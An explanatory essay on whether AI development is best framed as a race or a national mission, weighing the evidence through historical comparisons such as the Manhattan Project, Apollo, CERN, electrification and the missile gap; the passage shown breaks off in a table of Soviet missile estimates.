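# AI Development as a Race or a National Mission: The Framings, Their Historical Analogies and the Evidence

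## What is being claimed when AI is called a race or a mission?

Governments, companies and commentators often describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race, usually between the United States and China, or as a mission like the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In the race framing, AI development is a contest in which being first brings a large or lasting prize. In the mission framing, it is one organised effort towards a stated goal, on behalf of a nation or humanity. The two often appear together. In *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the executive order that set up a federal programme for AI in science, President Donald Trump said that America is in a race for global technology dominance in AI, and in the same paragraph called for a national effort comparable to the Manhattan Project.

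Writing about AI as a competition is well established. Researchers at CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, searched more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 for four ways of framing AI. They found competition more often than killer robots, an economic gold rush or a world without work.

People use "race" for at least four kinds of rivalry and "mission" for at least three kinds of undertaking, and a claim that is true of one kind can be false of another. Knowing what the developers are building helps to tell these kinds apart.

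### How a modern model is made

Most talk of an AI race is about general-purpose AI models, single programs that can write, translate, produce computer code and answer questions on almost any subject. A frontier model is one of the most capable of these at a given date. Developers make such a model by setting up a neural network, a web of simple processing units arranged in layers, and letting it learn from examples instead of writing its rules themselves. A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection between units, and learning consists of adjusting the weights.

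Developers build an AI model in stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. They first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training requires. In post-training, developers prepare the model for use by training it further on chosen examples and rewarding it for answers that people prefer or that a computer can check, such as code that passes its tests.

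Methods matter as much as chips and data. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind most of today's leading models. Researchers call it algorithmic progress when a better method reaches the same performance with less compute. The balance among the three changes over time. In the year or so before the *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out, gains came increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, and less from size alone.

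A finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, that is easy to copy. Some companies publish their weights, and anyone with the hardware can run these open-weight models. Others keep the weights private and sell access, but a rival can still train its own model on the stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. Some researchers have managed this with as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation needs a stronger model, it can bring a follower close to the leader but cannot by itself put the follower ahead. Building a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars by early 2026.

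### AGI, superintelligence and general-purpose technology

The goal of the race is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a stricter definition: a system at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive capacity and domain. A system that did most paid jobs better than people but wrote bad novels would meet only OpenAI's definition.

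Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Some researchers expect it soon after AGI, because AI that can do AI research could build AI that does the research even better, and so on. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) calls this loop an "intelligence explosion" and suggests that AI coding agents may already show its early stages.

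Economists more often class AI as a general-purpose technology, one that, like electricity, gets its value from spreading through many uses. (General-purpose AI, the similar phrase above, means only that one model can do many tasks.) This spread across firms, sectors and countries is called diffusion, and it can be slow. Electricity took decades to raise productivity measurably, according to the Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026). AGI could also be a general-purpose technology, so the two labels are compatible, but they suggest different prizes. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that a state might benefit from AGI by spreading it through its economy, without having led in developing it.

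### Four kinds of race

In an arms race, rivals build weapons against each other. James Lewis, a technology-policy specialist at CEPA, a Washington think tank, traces the idea's prominence to the late nineteenth century, when Britain and its European rivals competed to build more warships. Anyone could see who was ahead by counting battleships, though the count didn't show how well a navy would fight. The contest had no finish line, and a lead lasted until the other side launched more ships. Lewis thinks the term fits AI badly because AI is a software tool that private firms mostly build for profit. That seems right about chatbots but less so about drones. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) also rejects the race metaphor, but notes that Russia and Ukraine both deploy drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission.

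An innovation race ends with a patent or a product. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office on 14 February 1876. Bell got the patent, and the law made it valuable. AI companies mostly race to release products. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and by Arbel and Tokson's account the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own, R1, four months later. OpenAI won that race by releasing first, and its prize was a four-month lead over DeepSeek.

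Governments often talk about AI as something between an arms race and an innovation race. Stefka Schmid and three co-authors describe this framing in *Arms Race or Innovation Race*, a 2025 article from PEASEC, a German research group on technology and peace. In this framing, states see innovation as contributing to national security, and they pursue status along with their economic and military interests.

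The most dramatic kind of race is to a threshold, and nuclear weapons are the standard example. As the blogger Scott Alexander observes in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a country either has the bomb or lacks it, and there is no slightly worse bomb that destroys half a city. With stealth aircraft, by contrast, America's rivals simply had planes that were somewhat less stealthy. The first to cross the threshold wins, so progress should be measured by the distance left, which may be unknowable until somebody gets there. For AI, race advocates have in mind a system that would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reserve the word "race" for contests with a defined goal of this sort, and so write that "there is no GDP race".

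Countries do compete over GDP, but that competition is open-ended and many of them can do well at once. Alexander's example is electricity, which made Thomas Edison rich but left the balance of power between nations unchanged, and which every developed country now has. Lewis would measure this kind of rivalry by market share, along with revenue for companies and national income for countries. The Bennett School essay warns that observers project the nearly zero-sum fight for market share among leading AI firms onto nations. OpenAI loses a customer if DeepSeek takes one from it, but American hospitals lose nothing if Chinese hospitals start using AI.

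Who is ahead can depend on which race is meant. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* divides the contest into five races and puts the United States narrowly ahead in the race for AGI but in a far more precarious position in the other four. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) counts two contests, with different rules and stakes. Whatever the number, "America is ahead" has no definite meaning until the speaker names the race.

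### Three kinds of mission

A mission does not need a rival. The Genesis Mission is a national mission, and although the Genesis order opens with race language, its practical instructions hardly mention competition. Trump told the Secretary of Energy to list at least 20 scientific challenges in fields such as fusion and critical materials, and to report every year on a shared computing platform, including its links to the national laboratories, its users, its partnerships with companies, and the resulting publications and prototypes. None of these measures compares America with China. They also don't establish when the mission would be complete, whereas the Manhattan Project had to deliver a bomb.

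A company's mission is whatever its leaders choose. OpenAI's *Our principles* (April 2026) states the company's aim of giving as many people as possible access to truly general AI. The natural measure would be the number of people using it, but the company decides what counts as success. It can also change the mission. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the new principles as giving AGI less emphasis than the 2018 charter did.

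That charter sets out a mission for humanity, to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. OpenAI adds that it will consider the mission fulfilled if its work helps others achieve this outcome. It could therefore succeed even if someone else built AGI first, which would count as losing in a race. Measuring success would mean tracking how widely the benefits spread, which is much harder than tracking a launch date.

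One organisation can hold all of these aims at once. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman describe looking at AI through "commercial, national, and human" lenses. These aims overlap, but they can conflict. If a Chinese laboratory, helped by OpenAI's published research, built a safe AGI and shared it with the world, the mission in OpenAI's charter would be complete, but an American national mission to build AGI first would have failed.

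### The assumptions behind the strong version

The strong version of race framing combines the threshold race with the national mission. It holds that whoever gets AGI or superintelligence first will dominate, so the country should mount a crash programme, a project that spends far more than usual to reach a technical goal years sooner. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how this thinking spread through US policy circles after ChatGPT's release, as people there came to believe that AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever reached it first.

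This argument rests on four factual assumptions that evidence can support or undermine: there is a recognisable finish line, whoever crosses it first wins a large prize, a rival is pursuing the same goal, and money and organisation can produce progress. A mission that isn't also a race doesn't require the prize or the rival.

A fair test of the finish line is whether informed people would agree on the day someone crossed it, and at present they probably would not. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, put the chance that AI would outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50%. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few maintain that it is already here. The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* raises the possibility that AGI will emerge gradually, with no single milestone. Race advocates can reply that the line need not be AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum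 allow that the target could be any AI powerful enough to give a decisive strategic advantage. But then the line can be recognised only by the advantage it brings, so the first assumption depends on the second.

Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if it brought a very rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability and undermined other countries' ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. If capability rose gradually, other states could run their own projects and keep rough parity. So it matters whether AI has advanced suddenly or gradually, and how long leads have lasted. This history isn't conclusive, since a self-improving system might behave unlike anything before it.

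In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), former US national security adviser Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman describe eight possible worlds, which differ in whether AI is heading for superintelligence or a plateau, whether breakthroughs are easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier. They raise a new Manhattan Project as an option if superintelligence is reachable and hard to copy and China is racing. If China is not racing, they think such a mobilisation is probably unnecessary. If copying is easy, a single national champion adds little security, because rivals would soon have whatever it built.

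How much a rival's behavior should affect the decision to race depends on the payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the pro-racing view as a prisoner's dilemma, using numbers that show only the order of preference. Racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3 to each side, mutual racing 2 to each, and holding back while the other side races 0. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, since 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 0. Katzke and Futerman dispute this order. Given the dangers of war, of losing control of the system and of concentrated power at home, they think informed states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to. They call this a trust dilemma, in which the best choice depends mostly on what each side believes about the other. Budgets, policies and official statements are evidence of whether a rival intends to race. Rendall and colleagues judge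 that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

Whether money can buy progress depends partly on scaling laws, which Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* explains as the idea that performance improves at predictable rates as models, datasets and computing power grow. If they hold, a government can buy progress by buying chips and electricity. But the returns are log-linear, as Arbel and Tokson note, so each equal step in performance multiplies the resources needed by the same factor. If that factor were ten, a developer that spent $100 million on one step would need $1 billion for the next and $10 billion for the one after. A crash programme might bring a step or two forward. New methods are harder to buy in advance, so to test whether money can buy progress, we need to know how much of AI's past progress came from compute and how much from ideas, and whether one concentrated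 project would have found those ideas sooner than many competing ones did.

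## Which historical projects is AI compared with, and how well do they fit?

People who think a government can buy a technical breakthrough usually point to the Manhattan Project, which produced a working atomic bomb about three years after it began. They also cite Apollo, which landed astronauts on the Moon eight years after President John F. Kennedy proposed it. How much we can learn about AI from either success depends on what scientists already knew when the funding began and how they could tell that they had finished.

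### How the Manhattan Project worked

The physics behind the bomb was new but well established. James Chadwick identified the neutron in 1932, and in December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons could split uranium atoms. Each split releases energy and a few more neutrons, which can split further atoms. If enough uranium-235 is packed together, this chain reaction grows into an explosion. But uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium (Fehner and Gosling, 2012, *The Manhattan Project*). Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive reaction. The two are chemically identical and differ in mass by only about 1%, so they are very hard to separate.

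Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official history, lists what scientists most needed to know in the summer of 1940, which was whether a chain reaction would work, whether uranium-235 could be separated on a large scale, and whether they could get pure enough materials. They made quick progress. In 1941 Glenn Seaborg identified plutonium, which a nuclear reactor can make from the plentiful uranium-238, and found that it splits even more readily than uranium-235. Physicists had the essentials of the theory by about the summer of 1942, according to the chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar in Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project to the Manhattan Project*. That December, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction, and President Franklin Roosevelt gave final approval for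 the bomb.

Until then the work had been small. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *The Manhattan Project*, the US government spent about $15 million on fission research between 1939 and 1941. In 1944 the Army spent that much every six days. The decision to expand was far from inevitable. The administrators of American wartime research doubted that a bomb justified taking scientists from other work, until British colleagues persuaded them that it needed much less uranium than they had thought. Roosevelt then approved the programme, apparently without consulting anyone else.

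Nobody knew which way of making bomb fuel would work at scale, so General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge, paid for several at once. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, one plant forced uranium gas through barriers with tiny holes, which the lighter atoms passed through slightly faster. Another sent streams of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bent the paths of the lighter ones more. A third used heat to draw the lighter atoms to one end of a column. These began as competing methods, but engineers ended up running them in sequence. The heat plant raised the share of the lighter atoms, uranium-235, from 0.72% to 0.86%, the barrier plant raised it to 23%, and the magnetic plant raised it to an average of 84%. Groves's teams abandoned a fourth method, the centrifuge, which German and Austrian scientists perfected in the Soviet Union after the war.

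Plutonium offered a separate route to a bomb. Reactors at Hanford in Washington State turned uranium-238 into plutonium, and a chemical plant extracted about 225 grams of it from each ton of uranium fuel. The project also built plants to make heavy water, which could replace the graphite in the reactors if the graphite failed. The graphite worked, and the wartime project made little use of the heavy water.

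The scientists had planned to set off both kinds of bomb by firing one piece of fuel into another, as if from a gun. But in the summer of 1944 they found that plutonium from reactors contained an impurity that would start the reaction too early and waste most of the fuel. J. Robert Oppenheimer reorganised the Los Alamos laboratory around a different design, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides to more than twice its normal density. Explosives engineers had hardly ever attempted such precision. The episode is some evidence that a crash programme can solve a hard research problem, although this problem was narrow and everyone knew what a solution had to do.

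On 16 July 1945, the Manhattan Project tested its plutonium bomb design in the New Mexico desert. The Trinity test released energy equal to about 21,000 tons of TNT, and nobody who saw it could doubt that the bomb worked. The uranium bomb that the Army Air Forces dropped on Hiroshima three weeks later had not been tested, because the scientists trusted its gun design and had no uranium to spare. The project had made only three bombs by that summer. If it had been delayed by a few months, it might have produced none before the war ended.

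Groves kept the work secret by telling people only what their own jobs required. Operators at Oak Ridge adjusted dials without knowing that they were making fuel for a weapon. The Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking questions or visiting the sites, and congressional leaders let the War Department spend almost as much as it wanted. Despite the secrecy, the Soviet Union had several well-placed spies inside the project.

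### What the Manhattan Project and Apollo cost

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives $1.9 billion through the end of 1945, which includes plants, laboratories, materials and overheads but not the cost of adapting bombers to carry the weapons. Oak Ridge accounted for 63% of that total, Hanford for 21%, and Los Alamos, the laboratory most people associate with the project, for 4%. Wellerstein (2013) concludes in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that the project could be described as industrial production more than scientific research.

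At its peak, the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP) and 1% of federal spending. The Congressional Research Service dates this peak to 1946, which looks like a mistake. Brookings gives 1944 as the year of highest spending, and Wellerstein's figure of $2.5 million a day for 1944 comes to about $900 million for the year, or 0.4% of GDP.

The United States chose Apollo's goal by looking for something at which it could beat the Soviet Union. In April 1961, just after the Soviet Union had put the first person in space, Kennedy asked for a space programme that "promises dramatic results in which we could win" (The Planetary Society, *How much did the Apollo program cost?*). NASA had been studying a lunar landing since 1959, so it could answer quickly. In his *Special Message to the Congress on Urgent National Needs* on 25 May 1961, Kennedy called for landing a man on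 the Moon and returning him safely to Earth before the decade was out. NASA also had vaguer aims for Apollo, such as preeminence in space, but the landing, achieved in July 1969, was the one everybody could check.

Estimates of Apollo's cost differ because they include different things. The Congressional Research Service uses a NASA total of $19.4 billion for 1960 to 1973, which includes the first studies but not Skylab, the space station that followed. The Planetary Society's *Project Apollo Program Obligations* (2022) reaches $25.8 billion for the same years by counting hardware, facilities and overheads. Adjusting for inflation makes the estimates harder to compare. The NASA total comes to $98 billion in 2008 dollars, whereas *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) puts the cost of reaching the first landing at about $290 billion in 2025 dollars.

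Comparing shares of GDP avoids this conversion. Apollo spending also peaked at 0.4% of GDP, in 1966, when it was 2.2% of federal spending. These shares count only the $3.0 billion for Apollo, not the rest of NASA's $4.5 billion budget. In today's American economy of roughly $30 trillion, 0.4% would be about $120 billion a year.

### Four other comparisons

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Many Americans feared that the Soviets would come to control space, and in 1958 the US government created NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA. A "Sputnik moment" now means a rival's visible success that shocks a country into action, and commentators use the phrase when a foreign AI system does unexpectedly well. But Sputnik created urgency without setting a goal, and Congress didn't fund Apollo until 1961. The pursuit of prestige may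 be a closer parallel to AI development. The political scientist Joslyn Barnhart uses the space race to show how the pursuit of status drives technological competition. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) includes Barnhart's paper among the 43 works it covers.

China's favourite precedent is "Two Bombs, One Satellite". The Soviet Union helped China's nuclear programme at first but withdrew its experts in 1960. Chinese scientists tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, and launched a satellite in April 1970. Chinese officials and commentators treat this as proof that the state can overcome a foreign blockade by concentrating scarce money and talent, and they now apply the lesson to computer chips and AI. The history supports only the narrower claim that a state can do this when other countries have already shown that the technology works.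 A country catching up in AI is in a similar position, but a country trying to reach AGI first is not.

The Human Genome Project set out in 1990 to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA. Laboratories in six countries shared the work, and in 1996 their leaders agreed to publish new sequences within 24 hours. They announced completion in 2003, although other researchers filled the last gaps only in 2022. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein suggests the genome project as a better model than the atomic bomb for large collaborations between government, universities and companies. Its immediate product arguably had little practical use, but it left behind tools and methods that others could build on. People who want governments to fund open AI research draw the same lesson. Unlike AI developers, though, the genome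 scientists could count how many letters remained.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, began in 1954 with 12 member states, which pooled their money for accelerators that few of them could have afforded alone. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. Advocates of a "CERN for AI" hope that countries could share expensive computers in the same way. However, a public AI laboratory would have to compete with rich firms for chips and researchers, while CERN had no commercial rivals in particle physics.

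| Project | Maturity of the theory | Goal | Who pays | Secrecy | Civilian uses | Did one event mark success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Essentials known by 1942 | A working bomb | US government | Extreme | Few at first, nuclear power later | Yes, the Trinity test |
| Sputnik | High; mostly rocket engineering | A satellite in orbit | Soviet government | High until launch | Few at first, communications and weather satellites later | Yes, the launch |
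| Apollo | High; mostly engineering | A crewed Moon landing before 1970 | US government | Low | Mostly indirect | Yes, the 1969 landing |
| Two Bombs, One Satellite | Proven in other countries | Nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite | Chinese government | High | Few at first | One for each device |
| Human Genome Project | DNA well understood; reading it was slow | A list of three billion letters | Governments and charities | Very low | Medicine and research | Roughly; gaps remained after 2003 |
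| CERN | Strong theory with open questions | Open-ended research | Member states | Very low | Indirect, such as the World Wide Web | No |
| AI today | Working methods, no agreed theory of intelligence | Disputed | Mostly companies | Mixed: trade secrets and open-weight models | Very broad | Probably not |

AI is the only case in which companies provide most of the funding. It also has by far the widest civilian uses, and its goal is less definite than that of any other project except CERN.

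### Five differences and one likeness

The best-known comparison is with the Manhattan Project. *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, a 2019 paper by the historian of science Joseph Martin and the philosopher Marta Halina, first objects that the science is different. The Manhattan Project rewarded investment because it rested on principles that physicists already understood. Nobody has a comparable understanding of intelligence, even in animals, so a crash programme for AI would be a much riskier bet. This objection has weakened somewhat, since developers have learned to predict how performance improves as models grow, without any theory of intelligence. But they can't tell from those predictions how much improvement would amount to AGI.

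The strongest objection to comparing AI with the bomb still seems to be that the bomb was a more tightly constrained problem. Physicists knew that enough of the right atoms in a small enough space would explode, and they had to work out how to pack them together. AGI has no list of engineering problems to solve and no agreed test. A program that plays chess or recognises faces has a clear measure of success, but the comparison then applies only to that program, not to AI in general.

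Martin and Halina also see a difference in the researchers' circumstances. Many of Europe's best physicists had fled to the United States in the 1930s, and the war let the government gather them in remote laboratories under military secrecy. AI researchers, however, work for competing companies with their own incentives. Governments could try to bring them together, but Martin and Halina expect that many people who call for an AI Manhattan Project would be aghast at the methods the original used.

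The argument about money is out of date. In 2019 no government had an AI project near the scale of the Manhattan Project, and such sums seemed very hard to raise in peacetime. Congress had cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, in 1993 when its cost reached about $12 billion. Since 2019, companies have raised far more. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, assumes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle will make between $4 trillion and $9 trillion of capital investments over five years. Even the lower figure is $800 billion a year, more than six times what either historical project would cost annually if it took its peak share of GDP today. But the companies are splitting this money among rival efforts and, unlike the Manhattan Project, they have to earn it back. Ferguson calculates that the higher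 figure would require about $2.7 trillion in annual revenue.

Fear of a Nazi bomb also gave the Manhattan Project its urgency, although Germany was in fact far from building one. Martin and Halina wrote that concern about AI did not reach that level, but some officials now talk as if it does. Ferguson quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over". Urgency no longer separates the two cases as clearly as it did in 2019, whether or not such fears are justified.

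Martin and Halina accept only one likeness between the Manhattan Project and AI development, and they treat it as a warning. The project's scientists built the bomb but had little say over how governments used it. A group of Chicago scientists led by James Franck predicted a nuclear arms race and argued against dropping the bomb on a city, but officials overruled them. Martin and Halina expect politicians and generals to take similar control of whatever AI researchers produce. According to Wellerstein, however, the scientists disagreed among themselves. Oppenheimer and several other senior scientists opposed the Franck group's proposal, and Oppenheimer sat on the committee that recommended cities as targets. So even if researchers had more influence over how AI is used, they might not use it to argue for restraint.

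### A Manhattan Project for everything

People called for a new Manhattan Project for many other causes before AI. Wellerstein's examples include cancer, solar power, cybersecurity, nutritional supplements and protecting the island of Manhattan from rising seas. In American books, the phrase became common only after the Soviet Union fell. Wellerstein objects that people use it to mean little more than a big government investment, and so forget what the original was like. The original project was secret, so nobody called for it in public. It cost about five times the $400 million that the administrator Vannevar Bush had suggested to Roosevelt. Its purpose also changed, with hardly any debate, from deterring a German bomb to attacking Japan.

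Energy policy shows what can happen when people call for a new Manhattan Project or Apollo without the conditions those projects had. According to the Congressional Research Service, the federal government spent $118 billion (in 2008 dollars) on energy technology between 1974 and 2008, more than it spent on either project. The results disappointed many people. The government wanted energy that was secure, cheap and clean, and these aims sometimes conflicted. It also needed private buyers, so falling oil prices helped to end its synthetic fuels programme in 1986. In 2009 a bill in Congress proposed a "New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence" with seven separate goals, from nuclear fusion to more efficient buildings. When it was offered as an amendment, the House rejected it by 256 votes to 172.

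The Manhattan Project and Apollo each served one government customer and, unlike new energy technology, did not need firms and households to adopt anything, according to a 2010 study reported in Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* Most AI has to find users, so in this respect it is closer to energy technology than to the bomb. A system built only for an army or a spy agency would be an exception.

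Wellerstein does allow for another Manhattan Project if a country faces a threat as grave as a Nazi atomic bomb seemed to be. People who believe a rival's superintelligence would be such a threat can therefore accept much of this criticism and still want a crash programme.

### The case for the nuclear analogy

Many scholars defend some version of the comparison with nuclear weapons. Hatz summarizes the critics' objections that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology while AI is general-purpose, that software is easier to hide than uranium, that private companies lead AI development, and that people disagree about the risks. But Hatz argues that most of these objections apply to copying nuclear policies directly. Scholars also use nuclear history in ways that require much less similarity.

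The comparison with nuclear technology appeals to people partly because of the stakes. Both technologies are dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge can serve civilian and military ends, and both might change the balance of power or cause harm on a global scale. Nuclear weapons also arrived quickly. The United States bombed Hiroshima less than seven years after scientists discovered fission, and a government that had waited for proof that a bomb was possible would have had little time to prepare. This is a good reason to plan for sudden advances in AI, though it doesn't show that they are likely.

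Analysts also borrow concepts from nuclear history. During the Cold War, each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, which discouraged both from attacking. Dan Hendrycks and co-authors have adapted this idea as "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", suggesting that states could deter one another from seeking AI dominance because each could sabotage the other's AI projects. The two threats are not identical, but analysts can use the older theory to ask precisely where they differ.

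In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one study in Hatz's review concludes that Soviet leaders saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. An AI agreement that froze the leader's advantage might fail for the same reason. The plan has also encouraged some scholars to consider bolder forms of international control, since major governments once discussed them seriously. Soviet spies obtained secrets even from Los Alamos, so Toby Ord, whose work Hatz also reviews, argues that an AI laboratory should not put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will give it plenty of time later, before its rivals catch up.

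Ferguson uses the analogy more directly, while calling it "admittedly imperfect". In April 2026 the American company Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. Ferguson compares the months that followed to 1945–49, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, and worries that China might act before the gap grows. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, much longer than the six to 18 months within which Anthropic expected others to match Mythos. Ferguson still concludes that the two countries should negotiate limits on AI, so taking the nuclear comparison seriously does not have to mean supporting a race.

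These defences are strongest when they concern how governments behave around a dangerous technology. They give much less support to the idea that enough money and secrecy would produce AGI on schedule, because that depends on the science and the goal, which are where the two cases differ most.

### Electricity as the rival analogy

Martin and Halina propose the electrical grid as a better comparison. Private companies built it piece by piece, while people argued over its form and who should control it. Engineers gradually connected it to older systems, and governments had to regulate it before it could work at large scale. Its effects reached almost everywhere, but they did not come about on any single day.

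Factories show why the gains from electricity took so long to arrive. Thomas Edison's company opened a power station in New York in 1882, yet most American factory machinery still ran on steam or water power in 1900. Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts. Bigger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, which let them rearrange the building around the flow of work. By the 1920s, electricity drove most factory machinery.

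If AI follows this pattern, its largest economic effects will come after firms reorganise their work, perhaps long after the best models first appear. Getting many people to use AI well would matter more than being first to build a model, and several countries could gain at once. Governments would spend more effort on standards, power supply and training than on one secret laboratory. A crash programme would be a poor fit because it would have no single device to deliver.

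The comparison with electricity can also mislead. AI may increasingly help to build its successors, which power stations cannot do, so it could progress much faster than the spread of electricity suggests. A general-purpose technology can also help a country build a decisive weapon, as widespread electricity helped the United States build the atomic bomb. Groves chose Oak Ridge largely because the region had abundant electric power, and the site used about 1% of all the electricity generated in the country.

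## How often have technology races rested on a misjudged rival?

The Manhattan Project showed what a crash programme can build, but its founders thought they were racing Germany to the bomb when Germany was not building one. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl pair this case with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2022). They argue that some of the best-informed people of two generations raced when they didn't need to. A few years after the missile gap, American officials were also alarmed by Soviet plans for computers.

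### The German bomb

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first. German physicists had begun uranium research two years before the Americans, according to HistoryNet, and when the Allies damaged a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for reactors, the Germans quickly rebuilt it. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory where Fermi worked, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. Compton had no intelligence about German work but assumed that German scientists had reached the same conclusions as his own team, and he used the warning to argue for speeding up the American project.

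That same month, Germany decided against a large effort. Armaments minister Albert Speer and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, put Germany's entire wartime nuclear budget at about 10 million marks, or $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate. The Manhattan Project cost roughly 500 times as much. They conclude that Germany did not fail at a bomb programme, because it never started one. The historian Mark Walker thinks that whether Germany tried to build a bomb depends on what counts as trying, since its scientists did what they could with the resources they had. Popp and colleagues dispute that, but both sides agree that Germany never attempted the industrial effort a bomb required.

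British intelligence had largely reached this conclusion by the end of 1943. It had a spy in German scientific publishing, could easily account for the movements of the physicist Werner Heisenberg, and saw no sign of factories on the necessary scale. General Groves replied in early 1944 that he couldn't accept the conclusion as final while any definite possibility of a German bomb remained. He had already set up the Alsos mission, a unit of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies through Europe looking for nuclear work. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, studied papers found in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Groves seems to have remained unconvinced until the following spring. By then, Alsos had captured most of the key German scientists and seized uranium ore and thousands of documents, according to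 the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission (Europe)*.

The Germans had misjudged the Americans too. Britain held ten of the captured scientists at Farm Hall, a country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. When news of Hiroshima reached them, Heisenberg at first refused to believe that the bomb was atomic and blamed the report on an ill-informed American "dilettante".

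In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Walker finds it hard to imagine the United States spending so much on the bomb without credible reports of a German project, or the Soviet Union making a similar effort without the American project. By the time the Alsos mission established that Germany was not close to a bomb, the American project was nearly finished and had acquired other purposes. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos after it became clear there was no race.

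Belfield and Ruhl still think the scientists were right to push for the project in 1942, given how little they knew. Popp and colleagues calculate that Germany might have had a few plutonium bombs in 1944 if it had begun an aggressive programme by about mid-1940, though they rate its chances as low. A small chance of Hitler alone having the bomb was a strong reason to build one. By late 1944 the evidence had changed and this reason was much weaker, but the project carried on as before.

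### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Weeks later, the same type of rocket launched Sputnik. These events started the public alarm, as the former US diplomat Greg Thielmann recounts in RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021). According to a longer version, the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, in late 1957 the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have 100 ICBMs by 1960 and Air Force intelligence expected 500, but the Soviet Union had two at the end of 1960.

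The estimates for 1961 started high and fell quickly. The 1960 figures below come from a CIA memo, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

| Date of estimate | Source | Soviet ICBMs ready to launch in 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Air Force | 200 |
| 1960 | CIA | 150 |
| 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 |
| June 1961 | Joint intelligence estimate | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | Joint intelligence estimate | 10–25 |
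| Later historical count | Historians | 4 |

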